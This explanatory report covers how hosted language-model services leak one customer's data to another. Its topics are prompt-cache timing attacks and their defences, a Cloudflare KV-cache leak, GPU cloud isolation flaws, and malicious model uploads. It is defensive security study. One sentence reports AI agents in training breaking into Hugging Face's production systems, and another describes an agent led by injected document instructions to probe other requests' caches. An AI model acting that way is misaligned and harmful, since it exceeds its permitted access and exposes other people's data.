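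A provider's padding also protects only the connection that the provider controls. Many companies build chatbots on another company's API. Their server receives the padded or batched answer, unpacks it, and often streams it to the user one token at a time, in packets whose sizes leak information about the answer. Zhang and colleagues built a chatbot of this kind on GPT-4o. An observer between the chatbot and its user could identify the legal topic 89.2% of the time, against 80.7% for an observer of the API connection. Of the seven common arrangements they examined, only the chatbots that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run themselves had full protection, with batches padded to thousands of bytes.

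Customers who use an API can turn off streaming, but they then have to wait for the whole answer before seeing any of it, and an observer can still see its total length and how long it took. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier research in which the total number of tokens, estimated from the response time, was enough to suggest which language a model was translating into.

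## Timing leaks from shared prompt caches

A customer of a hosted model cannot see other customers' traffic but can time the answers to its own prompts. If the provider reuses the KV cache from one customer's prompt to answer another's, the second customer's answer starts sooner, and that customer can tell that somebody recently sent the same text. An attacker can use this timing only to confirm a guess at the text, whereas a faulty cache can return other people's text outright.

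### How a server recognises text it has processed

vLLM splits a prompt into blocks of 16 tokens and gives each block a lookup key (unrelated to the keys in the KV cache). It computes this with a hash function H, which turns any input into a short code and practically never gives two inputs the same one. Each lookup key also depends on the one before it:

key 1 = H(tokens 1 to 16)

key 2 = H(key 1, tokens 17 to 32)

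key 3 = H(key 2, tokens 33 to 48)

When a request arrives, the server looks up the keys of the prompt's blocks in order, reuses the stored results up to the first key it cannot find, and computes the rest. Changing one word changes the key of its block and of every later block, so only the beginning of a prompt can match. Two prompts share 124 blocks if they first differ around token 1,990, but none if they differ at token 5.

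Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured how much time caching saved on an Nvidia A100 GPU. When prompts shared a beginning of 2,119 tokens, the first output token took 149.6 milliseconds if the server had to process the whole prompt and 32.8 milliseconds if the beginning was cached. With a shared beginning of 1,447 tokens, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds. Providers say they keep cached beginnings for between about five minutes and 24 hours, according to Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*.

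### From one guess to a whole prompt

To test a guess, an attacker sends it as a prompt and limits the answer to one token, so that the response time is the time to first token. If the response comes faster than it does for random text of the same length, somebody has probably already sent the guessed text. The attacker can test each guess cleanly only once, because the test puts the guess in the cache.

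Guessing free text 16 tokens at a time is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows about 10⁸³ possible blocks. Prompts built from a template are much easier to guess. Addagada gives the example of an application whose prompts all read "Show transactions for account", followed by an account number and a month. An attacker who knows the template and suspects a particular account and month can check that guess with a single request, whatever the block size.

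PromptPeek, an attack by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, recovers a prompt one token at a time. It targets SGLang, a serving program that can match prompts token by token. Instead of measuring response times, PromptPeek exploits a scheduling rule that serves the waiting request with the longest cached beginning first:

1. The attacker starts from text it already knows or has recovered, and lists likely next tokens.
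2. It sends one request for each candidate, surrounded by dummy requests that keep the queue full.
3. The candidate that matches the victim's prompt has a longer cached beginning than the others, so the server answers it out of turn.
4. The attacker adds that token to the known text and repeats the process.

In simulations with a 13-billion-parameter model on one A100 GPU, PromptPeek succeeded 99% of the time when the attacker knew the template and wanted the user's input, 98% when the attacker knew the input and wanted the template, and 95% when the attacker knew neither. The 99% figure counts partly recovered inputs as successes. In one example, 60 requests were enough for an attacker who knew the template to learn a person's gender, age, weight and height.

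Sun and Xiao checked ten serving engines in October 2026, including SGLang's, and found that all of them handled requests in order of arrival by default. The signal PromptPeek relies on disappears under that rule, although a cached prompt still gets a faster answer.

### The 2025 audit of commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested whether 17 providers shared caches between customers. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the evidence had to overturn, was that nothing a service stored from one user's prompt affected how soon another user's answer began. They collected two sets of response times:

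- For a miss, a user sent 5,000 random letters, which nobody was likely to have sent before.
- For a hit, one user sent 5,000 random letters between one and 25 times. Another user then sent the same first 4,750 letters with a different ending.

Without shared caching, the two sets should look alike. Gu and colleagues took 250 timings of each kind and compared them with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

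D = maximum over all times t of (share of "hit" times up to t − share of "miss" times up to t)

They reported caching only if chance would produce a D that large less than once in 100 million tests, so a false positive was very unlikely. With 250 timings in each set, D had to be at least roughly 0.27. This would happen, for example, if 60% of the supposed hits but only 33% of the misses had arrived by some moment.

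Tests in September and October 2024 detected caching at eight providers. Seven shared a cache across all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, this affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search, but not the chat model tested. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as documented.

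The timing test could miss a cache. DeepSeek's service reported how many tokens it had taken from its cache, but its response times showed no difference. The audit also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model must be decoder-only, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The service reused cached work for the start of a prompt even when the ending was new, which works only if each token depends solely on earlier ones.

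Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service.

Gu and colleagues could not extract anyone's prompt, because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token and a single wrong token ends the match. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) had recovered prompts token by token in a simulation, but they point out that the attack faced no network delays, cleared the cache between measurements and needed over 200 measurements per token. On the services they audited, an attacker could realistically confirm a long, specific guess but not read an unknown prompt.

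### Why resellers undo the separation

Commercial APIs now separate caches by organisation, workspace or account, but a relay that uses one credential for all its customers looks like a single account to the provider. If Alice and Bob both use such a relay and Bob correctly guesses Alice's prompt, the provider reuses Alice's cached blocks.

Sun and colleagues call this loss of identity key pooling. Coding assistants make it easier to exploit because their instructions are public and long, and providers usually reuse only long prompt beginnings. Customers may have trouble finding out whether a relay pools keys, because a test that shows no reuse could mean either that the relay keeps customers apart or that the cache lookup failed. Resellers may also replace the model the customer chose with another. Sun and Xiao report that they and others have found relays merging customers' identities in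 production.

Sharing a prompt cache across a whole account can also be too broad. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao point out that an AI agent may read a document containing malicious instructions and follow them, testing guesses about other requests in its own company's account. Someone with a stolen API credential could do the same.

### Defences

Sun and Xiao rate an attack by its one-shot advantage, which allows one test per secret:

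advantage = P(answers "cached" when the text is cached) − P(answers "cached" when it is not)

Guessing scores 0 and certainty scores 1. An attacker who is right 99% of the time in both cases scores 0.98.

#### A separate cache for each customer

A provider can add a salt, a value specific to the customer, to the first lookup key:

key 1 = H(salt, tokens 1 to 16)

Each customer's salt changes their first cache key and all later keys, which depend on the first, so two customers who send the same prompt never match each other's blocks. Addagada derives the salt from a secret on the server and the customer's identity, which takes just over a microsecond. vLLM accepts a salt with each request, and both its documentation and Fireworks' documentation cite timing attacks as the reason for isolating caches.

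Salting stops customers from reusing each other's cache entries. The resulting loss of throughput depends on what they send. In tests for *Isonomy*, separating accounts kept 94.5% of the throughput of a fully shared cache when customers mostly repeated their own text, but only 80.2% when many of them used the same documents.

To reduce the overhead, Addagada suggests adding the salt only where a prompt diverges from its public template. For a template of 2,000 tokens followed by 119 private ones, this would keep an estimated 93% of the caching benefit, though that figure is extrapolated. Current serving programs lack the setting this method needs, and other customers could still find out that somebody had used the template.

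#### Sharing only some text

SafeKV, a system from 2025, keeps new cache blocks private until a detector judges them harmless, so its protection depends on the detector's accuracy. Even harmless text can reveal private information, because a private question may influence which public document a system retrieves.

CacheSolidarity (2026) records which customer wrote each cache block. It lets the first other customer reuse a block as usual, then restricts later reuse. But an attacker needs only the response from that first reuse, and Sun and Xiao detected cache hits with an advantage of about 0.98. They did almost as well by detecting the restrictions, which revealed where an earlier customer's request had matched.

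#### Random noise

Addagada's system, KVGov, relies mainly on salting, but it also varies response times at random, with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. In a simulation where cache hits took 5 milliseconds and misses took 50, this noise reduced the success rate of a timing version of PromptPeek from 100% to less than 1%. Another simulated attack, which relied on knowing whether a text was in the cache, still succeeded every time.

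The simulation also made the gap much smaller than the 117 milliseconds Addagada measured on the A100. With that gap and no other disturbance, an attacker who set the cutoff halfway between the two times would be right about 99.8% of the time.

#### Delaying hits until they look like misses

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) relies on the fact that recovering an unknown text takes many guesses with the same beginning and different continuations. It counts the continuations each user tries after a sensitive beginning. It answers the first at full speed. If the user quickly tries a second, it starts delaying responses until they are slower than about 97% of recent cache misses of similar length. It delays the whole stream by the same amount, because delaying only the first token would release the next few in a telltale burst.

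Mirage's count decays by 0.5% a second, so a user who has made two quick guesses must wait about 138 seconds to return to full speed. On a 14-billion-parameter model, Mirage cut the success rate of an attack that guesses single tokens from 92.4% to 0.2%. On a smaller model, an ordinary first visitor waited 150 milliseconds, compared with 418 milliseconds for someone making repeated guesses. With many tenants, the server handled about 1.6 times as much traffic as it did with separate caches. But Mirage counts each logged-in user separately, so an attacker with ten accounts gets ten undelayed guesses.

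Isonomy goes further and treats every request as a separate customer by default, though all requests still share one cache. If a request uses cached blocks from outside its own group, Isonomy delays the answer until it would have been ready without them. That time is hard to estimate because services tend to send a request to a server that already has its beginning cached, so without those blocks the request might have joined a different queue. Isonomy identifies the server that would have received the request and predicts the delay there, adding some randomness to cover prediction errors.

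On eight servers, Isonomy reduced the advantage from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07. In a two-server test, it kept 98.4% of the throughput of unprotected sharing, more than separating accounts did. It delayed cache hits by an average of 340 milliseconds and misses by 19 milliseconds. A second version fills the skipped places with other requests' work or dummy tokens instead of predicting the delay, but it wasted so much computation that separating accounts performed better.

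### The time saved reaches everyone in the queue

Mirage and Isonomy delay the answer but still let the GPU skip the work. Sun and Xiao's *Where the Savings Go* examines what happens to the GPU time this saves.

At each step, a serving program takes waiting requests in order of arrival until it reaches a limit, which was 2,048 tokens in most of Sun and Xiao's tests. It starts the next step immediately if any requests are still waiting. When a request hits the cache, its cached tokens don't count towards the limit, so every request behind it moves forward. Each of those requests saves the full time that the cached tokens would have taken to process.

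On an idle server with an L40S GPU, a 1,024-token cache hit made each of 16 later requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can send those later requests itself, using random text, and time them to learn whether its guess hit the cache. Delaying the response to the guess doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to look at that response.

A guess of only 16 tokens is enough if the attacker chooses the request lengths to fit the steps. It sends four requests in quick succession:

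1. A request of 4,096 random tokens fills two steps.
2. The probe contains the 16-token guess and, say, 1,000 random tokens.
3. The first listener has 1,048 random tokens.
4. The last listener has 2,048 random tokens and keeps the next step full.

If the guess is in the cache, the probe and first listener need 1,000 + 1,048 = 2,048 tokens of work, which exactly fill the third step. If it is not, they need 2,064, so the listener's last 16 tokens wait for another step. The listener's answer then arrives about 305 milliseconds after the first request's instead of 153. The advantage was between 0.985 and 0.989 for guesses of 16 to 2,048 tokens.

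#### On a busy server

Other customers' requests blur these times, so Sun and Xiao count steps instead. They send one group of listeners before the probe and another after it. Listeners that finish in the same step receive their answers together, so the attacker can see where each step ended and whether the probe took up the room it would need without a hit. Depending on the length of the guess, this takes 20 to 176 requests. The researchers replayed recorded traffic from Microsoft's Azure to simulate the other customers:

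| Setting | Length of guess in tokens | One-shot advantage |
|---|---|---|
| One server, up to half of capacity | 256 to 4,096 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Two servers, a quarter or half of capacity | 4,096 | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Four servers, a quarter or half of capacity | 1,024 | 0.60 to 0.71 |
| Four servers that take requests in turn | 1,024 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| 70-billion-weight model, a quarter of capacity | 4,096 | 0.98 |
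| 70-billion-weight model, half of capacity | 4,096 | 0.44 |

On one server at a quarter or half of capacity, the probe's own response time gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for a 1,024-token guess. Hiding that time would therefore have removed only a weak signal. Sending requests to the four servers in turn helps because the probe often reaches a server that doesn't hold the text, but honest customers lose the benefit of the cache for the same reason. An attacker who sent a copy of the probe to each server recovered an advantage of 0.34 to 0.41.

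In a more realistic test, a program looked up passages from Wikipedia to answer a victim's questions. An attacker who knew when the victim asked a question had to identify which of four passages the program had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time when the server was idle and 85% when it was running at half capacity.

#### Getting a clear moment

The reading is most reliable if no one else's request arrives in the middle. Consider a 1,024-token guess on one server at half of capacity, where other customers send 2.27 requests a second. The attack needs 51 requests in the critical window. If the attacker sends them at 655 a second, the last goes out 50/655 = 0.076 seconds after the first. The window would last about 0.022 seconds even if they all went out at once, so its total length is

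*w* = 0.022 + 50/655 ≈ 0.098 seconds

If the other requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, the chance that none falls in the window is

P = e^(−2.27 × 0.098) ≈ 0.80

If the provider enforced its rate limit every second, the attacker would need a limit of about 3,000 requests a minute to send this burst, or several accounts to spread it over. An uninterrupted burst is less likely on a busier service. With 100 other requests a second, the chance would be only 11%, even if the attacker sent the whole burst at once. But interruptions are often harmless. In tests with short requests from other customers, Sun and Xiao still read 4,096-token guesses perfectly at up to 80 requests a second.

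#### How much delay would hide the signal

Adding random noise to every response works poorly, because the attacker can average it out over many listeners. If the hit shifts the listeners by *s*, the noise has standard deviation *σ*, and there are *k* listeners in each of two groups, then with negligible noise from the server itself

advantage ≥ 2Φ((*s*/*σ*) × √(*k*/8)) − 1

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. A full step lasts 156 milliseconds, so with KVGov's 20 milliseconds of noise and just one listener in each group, the attacker is guaranteed 2Φ(2.76) − 1 = 0.994.

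Sun and Xiao also tried exponentially distributed delays, most of them short and a few very long. To reduce the advantage to 0.1 on an idle server, they had to delay each response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, or 9 to 16 times the shift. Delays that long would often add more time than the cache saved customers.

#### What tenants can gain without a leak

Sun and Xiao also prove a limit that applies to any defence. Suppose no attacker within the rate limits can achieve an advantage above *ε*, and *k* other accounts have used a certain text. Let *R* be the range of whatever benefit a tenant cares about, such as its average waiting time up to a timeout. Then

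average benefit to the tenant from that shared text ≤ *R* × *k* × *ε*

This follows from replacing the text with random text in one account's requests at a time. Each replacement can change the tenant's view by at most *ε*, because otherwise an attacker in the tenant's place could detect the difference. After *k* replacements, nobody else has the text, so the total benefit from sharing it cannot exceed the effect of *k* such changes. With a range of 2 seconds, ten accounts and *ε* = 0.001, a tenant would save at most 0.02 seconds on average, and with *ε* = 0 it would save nothing.

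The provider could still save energy by skipping the repeated work and releasing every answer on the schedule it would have followed without sharing the cache, but users would wait just as long. Because it doesn't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, it would have to add a safety margin to every step that might contain a cache hit. Sun and Xiao estimate that on a continuously busy server, these margins would take 0.4 to 50 seconds to add up to the time saved by one 1,024-token hit.

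They therefore recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another. A relay would have to tell the provider which group each request belongs to, since the provider cannot infer this from the relay's account.

### Whether Mirage and Isonomy meet the objection

Mirage does not address attacks that use listeners. Yan and Zhang assume an attacker who times its own guesses and watches the order in which the answers return. Their design deliberately leaves the GPU free to serve other requests at full speed, which the listeners detect. The listeners contain random text, which would not trigger Mirage's delay. Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage itself, but on SGLang, the program it runs on, listeners detected hits with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.98 when the server took requests in order of arrival.

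Mirage also has a narrower aim, which is to stop an attacker from recovering an unknown text over many guesses. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that the first guess may leak, so Mirage does little to protect someone whose account number the attacker already suspects.

Sun and Xiao also created Isonomy, and they accept that listeners can detect hits in a laboratory. Their defence assumes that in a large service, one request may have no visible effect on another. They prove that listeners' advantage in detecting a hit is at most how well they can detect the request's presence when it hits plus how well they can detect it when it misses. It follows that customers who cannot detect another customer's request at all also cannot tell whether it hit.

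In tests on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs, a prompt of at least 98,000 tokens clearly slowed its own answer, so timing distinguished it from a short prompt with an advantage of 0.76 or more. For a request sent just after the long prompt, the upper bounds on the advantage were 0.019 at Anthropic, 0.037 at OpenAI and 0.035 at Gemini, all within measurement noise. Doubling the largest of these bounds gives a limit of 0.074 on the advantage for detecting a cache hit.

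The two papers are compatible because the limit on tenants' gains grows with the number of accounts. Thousands of customers can each wait a little less without any single cache hit being visible. The evidence from the commercial APIs covers only the routes and measurements that Sun and Xiao tried. Their listening requests to those APIs had 64 tokens each, and they did not report sending the carefully sized bursts that worked in the laboratory.

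A company running vLLM on a few GPUs is much closer to the laboratory set-up, and Isonomy's delays alone would probably not protect the company's users. Sun and Xiao intend Isonomy only for services that pass their test, which any customer can run without access to the servers.

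## Faults that expose one customer to another

Ordinary software or configuration errors can also expose one customer's data to another, without the recipient having to measure anything. In August and September 2026, for example, a fault at Cloudflare put text from some customers' prompts into other customers' answers.

### Strangers' text in GLM-5.3's answers

GLM-5.3 is an open model that Cloudflare hosts on its Workers AI service. In Cloudflare's *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026), the company traced the leak to a configuration mismatch that triggered a bug in SGLang. The service accepted prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the KV cache on the prefill GPUs had room for only 681,280, or 65% of that. Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch and expected SGLang to refuse any prompt that didn't fit, as Cornelißen explains in *GLM-5.3 auf Workers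 AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026). SGLang did refuse, but the request carried on anyway:

1. A customer sends a prompt of, say, 700,000 tokens. It is within the advertised limit, so the service accepts it and reserves cache pages for all of it.
2. On the prefill side, SGLang finds that the prompt is too long, marks the request as rejected and replaces the prompt with a one-token placeholder.
3. A later piece of code checks whether the request has finished, but not whether SGLang has rejected it, so the request continues.
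4. Prefill processes the placeholder and writes a single page of the cache.
5. Decode reads all the reserved pages. Except for that one, they still contain whatever earlier customers' requests left there.

If a page held 64 tokens, a prompt of this length would have 10,938 pages, and 10,937 of them would hold data left over from earlier requests. Serving programs usually don't erase pages between requests, because overwriting them is faster. The model used the leftover keys and values as if they belonged to the customer's own prompt. The customer received a fluent answer with the normal success code.

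This happened 155 times between 27 August and 9 September. The requests looked like ordinary work with very long prompts, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had deliberately exploited the fault. Someone who knew of the fault could have triggered it at will, but probably could not have chosen whose data came back, since that depended on which pages the server happened to reserve.

Cloudflare had missed two chances to catch the fault. Its launch tests checked status codes and streaming, but not whether the answers made sense. Another SGLang user had publicly reported the bug on 6 July, but as nonsense output, not a leak. The two are easy to confuse when a test server has only one user, because there is no text from other people to recognise.

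Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic reported the leak on 8 September. Cloudflare declared an incident the next day, reproduced the leak within 25 minutes, and withdrew the model from public use until it had fixed the configuration that evening. On its status page that day, Cloudflare mentioned only "increased errors", according to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026). It published a full account on 26 October, a week after SGLang released a corrected version. Publishing the cause earlier would have helped attackers find other companies' unpatched servers, but Cloudflare could still have warned its own customers privately. Neither Digital Matters nor Cornelißen found any statement in Cloudflare's report that it had done so. The length of a prompt identifies who received other people's data, but finding out whose data it was takes more work.

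### Whether Cloudflare's page check could have caught it

On 3 August, 24 days before the launch, Cloudflare had described a safeguard against mix-ups in the KV cache. At Cloudflare's volume, even a one-in-a-billion mistake would occur regularly. The server therefore gives every page of the cache a tag, which changes whenever the page is assigned to a new request. It also records which pages and tags each request should be using, and checks that the tags still match before decode reads the cache.

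Suppose Alice's request uses page 12, which has tag 5. When her request ends, the server gives page 12 to Bob and changes the tag to 6. If a bug then makes Alice's request read page 12 again, the server finds tag 6 instead of tag 5 and aborts her request before she sees any of Bob's data.

Judging from the two descriptions, this check would probably not have stopped the GLM-5.3 leak. The over-long requests read pages that the server had properly reserved for them, so the tags should have matched. The leak happened because prefill had never filled those pages. Cloudflare also enables the check separately for each deployment, so it may not have been running on GLM-5.3.

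The check covers only some mix-ups, but it slows the system very little. In Cloudflare's test, it reduced throughput by 0.38% to 0.79% and raised the 95th-percentile latency, the time within which 95% of requests finish, by 0.42% to 0.80%. The test used a mid-sized model, prompts of 8,192 tokens and at most eight requests at a time, so the slowdown could be different on a busier server or with much longer prompts.

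A much simpler comparison would have prevented the leak, because 681,280 is less than 1,048,576. Cloudflare now compares the two figures before it deploys a model, and has enlarged the prefill cache to about 2.04 million tokens. SGLang now rejects over-long prompts before any data moves between machines. Its developers released version 1.0 on 4 December (LMSYS, *Announcing SGLang v1.0*, 2026). PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026) reports that the new version refuses to start with some bad settings that earlier versions only warned about. Refusing to start is a sensible response to a cache smaller than the prompts it must hold, because operators under pressure to launch can easily overlook a warning.

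#### Data that arrives too late

While fixing this bug, SGLang's developers described a wider class of faults in services that run prefill and decode on separate machines. The prefill machine's network card writes the KV cache directly into the decode machine's memory, which is fast but makes it hard to stop a transfer cleanly:

1. Alice's request reserves pages on the decode machine, and the prefill machine starts sending data to them.
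2. Alice cancels the request. The decode machine releases her pages and gives them to Bob's request.
3. The rest of Alice's data arrives and overwrites part of Bob's.

Bob's answer may then draw on Alice's prompt. A use-after-free error occurs when a program keeps using memory it has already given back, and SGLang's developers call this version "distributed use-after-free". Cornelißen reports that it affected default configurations going back to early 2025. Versions 0.5.21 and 0.5.22 protect the common set-ups, but older release lines do not get the fixes. A single server that does both prefill and decode, without such transfers, is not affected.

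SGLang also offers an optional checksum, a short code computed from the data, which lets the decode machine test whether the cache it received matches what the prefill machine sent. It is off by default because of the extra work, and it doesn't yet support every model design. The page tags and the checksum cover different faults. These judgements are again inferences from how each one works:

| Fault | Page tags | Checksum of the transfer |
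|---|---|---|
| A request reads a page that now belongs to someone else | Detect it | Probably misses it |
| A request reads its own pages before prefill has filled them, as with GLM-5.3 | Probably miss it | Detects it only if it covers the unfilled pages |
| Late data overwrites another request's page | Probably miss it | Detects it if the data arrives before the comparison |

If every page had been erased before reuse, the GLM-5.3 leak would have exposed only meaningless, harmless data. Erasure would not protect against data that arrives after the page has been reassigned.

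### What SemiAnalysis found at GPU clouds

The systems a provider uses to manage its servers and networks can also expose tenants to each other. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) describe tests of 32 clusters from 25 GPU cloud companies between April and July 2026. They work with SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on AI infrastructure and rates these companies. They looked only for publicly known flaws and configuration errors, demonstrated cross-tenant attacks between accounts they controlled, and reported their findings to every provider.

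#### Shared control of the servers

Many GPU clouds use Kubernetes, a program that decides which server runs each container. Its control plane tracks the servers and jobs and sends commands to an agent on every server. One provider used the open-source vCluster to give each tenant what looked like a private Kubernetes cluster, but all tenants' containers ran on the same group of servers.

Nanos and colleagues could see other tenants' project names and details of the physical servers. The installed software was more than two years out of date. The rules meant to block traffic between tenants did not work properly, and the agent on each server accepted connections from the public internet. Together, these faults left three possible routes into another tenant's containers. The team built an attack using one of these routes in an afternoon and ran code in a second account that the provider had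 set up for them.

One of the other tenants was a company selling access to open models, partly through OpenRouter. An intruder could have read its customers' prompts and possibly changed the models' answers. If a user let a coding agent run commands without approval, a forged answer could have led it to install malware on the user's computer. The provider fixed the faults only after several reminders over a few months, mainly by upgrading vCluster.

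vCluster's maker replied in vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026). It accepted the findings but blamed the provider, which had used "shared nodes" (servers that several tenants use at once) although the documentation recommends private ones for customers who must be kept strictly apart. A separate control plane does nothing to stop a program from breaking out of its container on a server that two tenants share. vCluster added that private nodes also need separate networks, and that any form of isolation can fail if an operator configures it badly.

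The reply is technically sound, but vCluster also sells products for setting up private nodes, which it made generally available only in August 2025. If the provider's copy of vCluster was as old as the rest of its software, the recommended option did not yet exist in finished form when the provider installed vCluster. That doesn't excuse two years without an upgrade, but it suggests that a reasonable design from 2023 or 2024 can become unsafe just because nobody has revisited it.

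#### A monitoring key that opened everyone's records

Another provider gave each tenant a web dashboard for monitoring that tenant's machines. Nanos and colleagues noticed that theirs also showed another tenant's machine. After the provider corrected this, the researchers found that the dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements. The provider had separated tenants only in what the dashboard displayed, so anyone who used the key directly could bypass the separation.

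The records included GPU use, project names, network traffic and the customers of companies that resold the provider's machines. They also included request counts and times to first token from tenants' copies of vLLM. Banks, telephone companies, research institutes and a national intelligence agency were among the tenants. Nanos and colleagues do not report finding prompts or weights in these records, but a competitor could still learn roughly how much a company was training and when it was serving customers. Side-channel attacks on NVLink and caches recover the same kind of information with far more effort. The correct design is to check the tenant's identity where the data is stored, so that a tenant's key cannot fetch another tenant's records.

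#### Missing keys on the internal network

GPU servers in a cluster often exchange data over InfiniBand, a fast network that uses several kinds of numeric key for security. Partition keys allow two machines to communicate only if they belong to the same partition. Another kind of key stops unauthorised machines from changing the network's configuration.

One provider created a new partition for SemiAnalysis but left the default one active, and did not properly protect the network's directory. A standard diagnostic program therefore listed 532 hostnames and endpoints, some of which belonged to other customers. Nanos and colleagues stopped there, so they did not show that they could read data from those machines.

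At another provider, the four rented servers could not reach each other through the usual test but could detect 80 machines on the network. The provider had not set a key to protect against configuration changes. It said it had not finished commissioning the cluster because it was rushing to hand over the machines. It also kept a single key that gave full control of every server in the cluster, so anyone who stole that key could have taken over all of them.

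#### Network cards that outlast a wipe

Even a customer who rents a whole server gets hardware that earlier tenants have used. Many GPU servers contain an NVIDIA BlueField card, a small computer with its own processor, memory and operating system. Providers use it to run the firewall and keep tenants' networks apart.

By default, the card trusts the administrator of the server it sits in. This is reasonable in a company's own data centre, but in a cloud that rents out whole servers, the administrator is the tenant, whom the card is supposed to restrict. A tenant who can reach the card's internal computer may be able to change its firewall rules or replace its software.

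Wiping the server's disk doesn't undo such changes, because the card keeps its software in its own storage. A hostile tenant could therefore leave changes that affect the next customer. Nanos and colleagues checked only a few providers and found at least one server where the path to the card was open, but they did not report finding altered cards. Providers can close the path by putting the card into a mode that treats the server as untrusted, and can reinstall the card's software between tenants.

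Ordinary disks can cause the same problem. In September 2026 Cloudflare (2026) described a flaw in its Containers service that could expose data left on a disk by earlier workloads. Researchers at the company Accomplish had reported it. In an early example of the same failure to erase old data, researchers recovered deleted files from Amazon's public machine images.

#### How far the tests can be generalised

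SemiAnalysis stands to gain from alarming findings, since it sells research and promotes its ratings and a free auditing tool in the same article. It names few of the providers with faults and doesn't say how many of the 25 had each fault. The tests show that serious faults existed at companies with important customers, but they don't support the word "most" in the article's title.

There are still reasons to take the individual cases seriously. vCluster knew about its case before publication and helped with the provider's design. SemiAnalysis says that in every case either the provider confirmed a fix in writing or the testers verified it themselves. When one provider's marketing staff twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or reword an earlier statement about visible endpoints, it kept the finding and corrected only the month of the test.

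### When a customer's model is a program

Managed platforms that accept customers' own models face a more basic problem, because a model is often a program as well as a set of weights. Running a customer's model can therefore mean running untrusted code.

Many older model files use pickle, a Python format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which the computer follows as it loads the file. Whoever made the file can add other instructions. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the model's numerical weights and their labels, so the weights are safe to load, but many platforms also let customers upload a container with any code the model needs.

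In 2024 the security company Wiz published tests of three such platforms:

- On Hugging Face, which hosts models and runs them for visitors, researchers uploaded a model that executed their code when the service loaded it. From there they obtained credentials belonging to the server and gained wider access to the shared cluster, which could have exposed other customers' models.
- Replicate runs models in containers. Wiz's container could reach a queue that handled several customers' requests. An attacker could have read other people's prompts there and altered the results they received.
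- On SAP AI Core, a platform for business customers, the researchers started with an ordinary training job. They got around its network restrictions, found internal services that did not ask for a password, and became administrators of the cluster. That gave them access to customers' private files and to credentials for their accounts on other clouds.

All three companies fixed the problems. In each case, the container ran the customer's code as intended, but the services around it trusted any request from inside the provider's network. Scanning uploaded models for malicious code would help only a little, because a platform that allows arbitrary code cannot reliably tell harmful code from code that is merely unusual. It is safer to assume that every model is malicious and limit what it can access.

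Companies that download public models to their own servers take a risk similar to that of tenants who start public machine images. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, lists a case in SGLang where loading weights from a Hugging Face repository could run code hidden in the file. Another flaw let customers reach internal services and secrets by including an image link in a request. PyTorchKR reports that a fix to block links to private addresses was ready but was left out of version 1.0, so operators cannot assume that the newest release contains every security fix.

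A flaw of this kind in the serving program can expose everyone using the server. In November 2026 an intruder exploited one in SGLang to run code on an inference server at NEAR AI (2026), a company that sells private inference. The intruder could have seen customers' requests as they were processed that day, including those sent in confidential mode. That mode used a trusted execution environment, which keeps the machine's owner out but cannot protect data from a flaw in the software running inside it. The intruder also used the server to reach older systems and download the account details of about 100 users and the chat histories, settings and logs of 18 agents.

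Datasets can carry hostile content too. According to Nanos and colleagues, AI agents that OpenAI was training broke into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026 through the service that processes uploaded datasets.

#### Breaking out of a container

A provider needs a helper program to connect a container to a GPU before the container starts, and this helper runs with full control of the host. NVIDIA's helper had a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which Wiz named NVIDIAScape. The helper accepted some settings from the customer's container image, and an attacker could use one of them to make the helper run code from that image with its own privileges. The attacker could then control the host and every other container on it.

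NVIDIA fixed this in version 1.17.8 of its Container Toolkit, which no longer passes such settings to the helper. A year later, SemiAnalysis's testers still escaped from containers at several providers. Each host at those providers was a virtual machine, so the testers gained control of that machine but not of the physical server. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine. If a provider had relied on containers alone, the same escape would have given an attacker access to everything on the server.

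Even well-run clouds have trouble keeping software up to date. SemiAnalysis gives Microsoft's Azure one of its higher ratings, and Azure's Kubernetes service had safe versions of the container software. But the NVIDIA drivers in both Azure environments that SemiAnalysis tested were older than the recommended minimum. A lower-rated provider failed all four version checks that SemiAnalysis showed for it.

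### Permissions that reach too far

On the large clouds, a managed service acts on a customer's behalf through a role, which is an identity with a list of permissions. The service needs some access to storage and machines, but providers have often granted more than it needs so that everything works straight away.

In May 2025 the security company Aqua described default roles for several Amazon services, including SageMaker, that had full access to all of a customer's storage. If a data scientist loaded a malicious model into SageMaker, its code could have used that role to change other services' files and eventually take over those services. Amazon narrowed the default permissions.

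Orca Security reported a related weakness in Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning that July. The platform ran some scripts that it kept in the customer's own storage. Anyone who could edit files there could change a script, and the platform would run the new version with the permissions of a more powerful account. Microsoft considered access to that storage equivalent to access to the computing resources, but it changed the platform to run a saved copy of the script instead.

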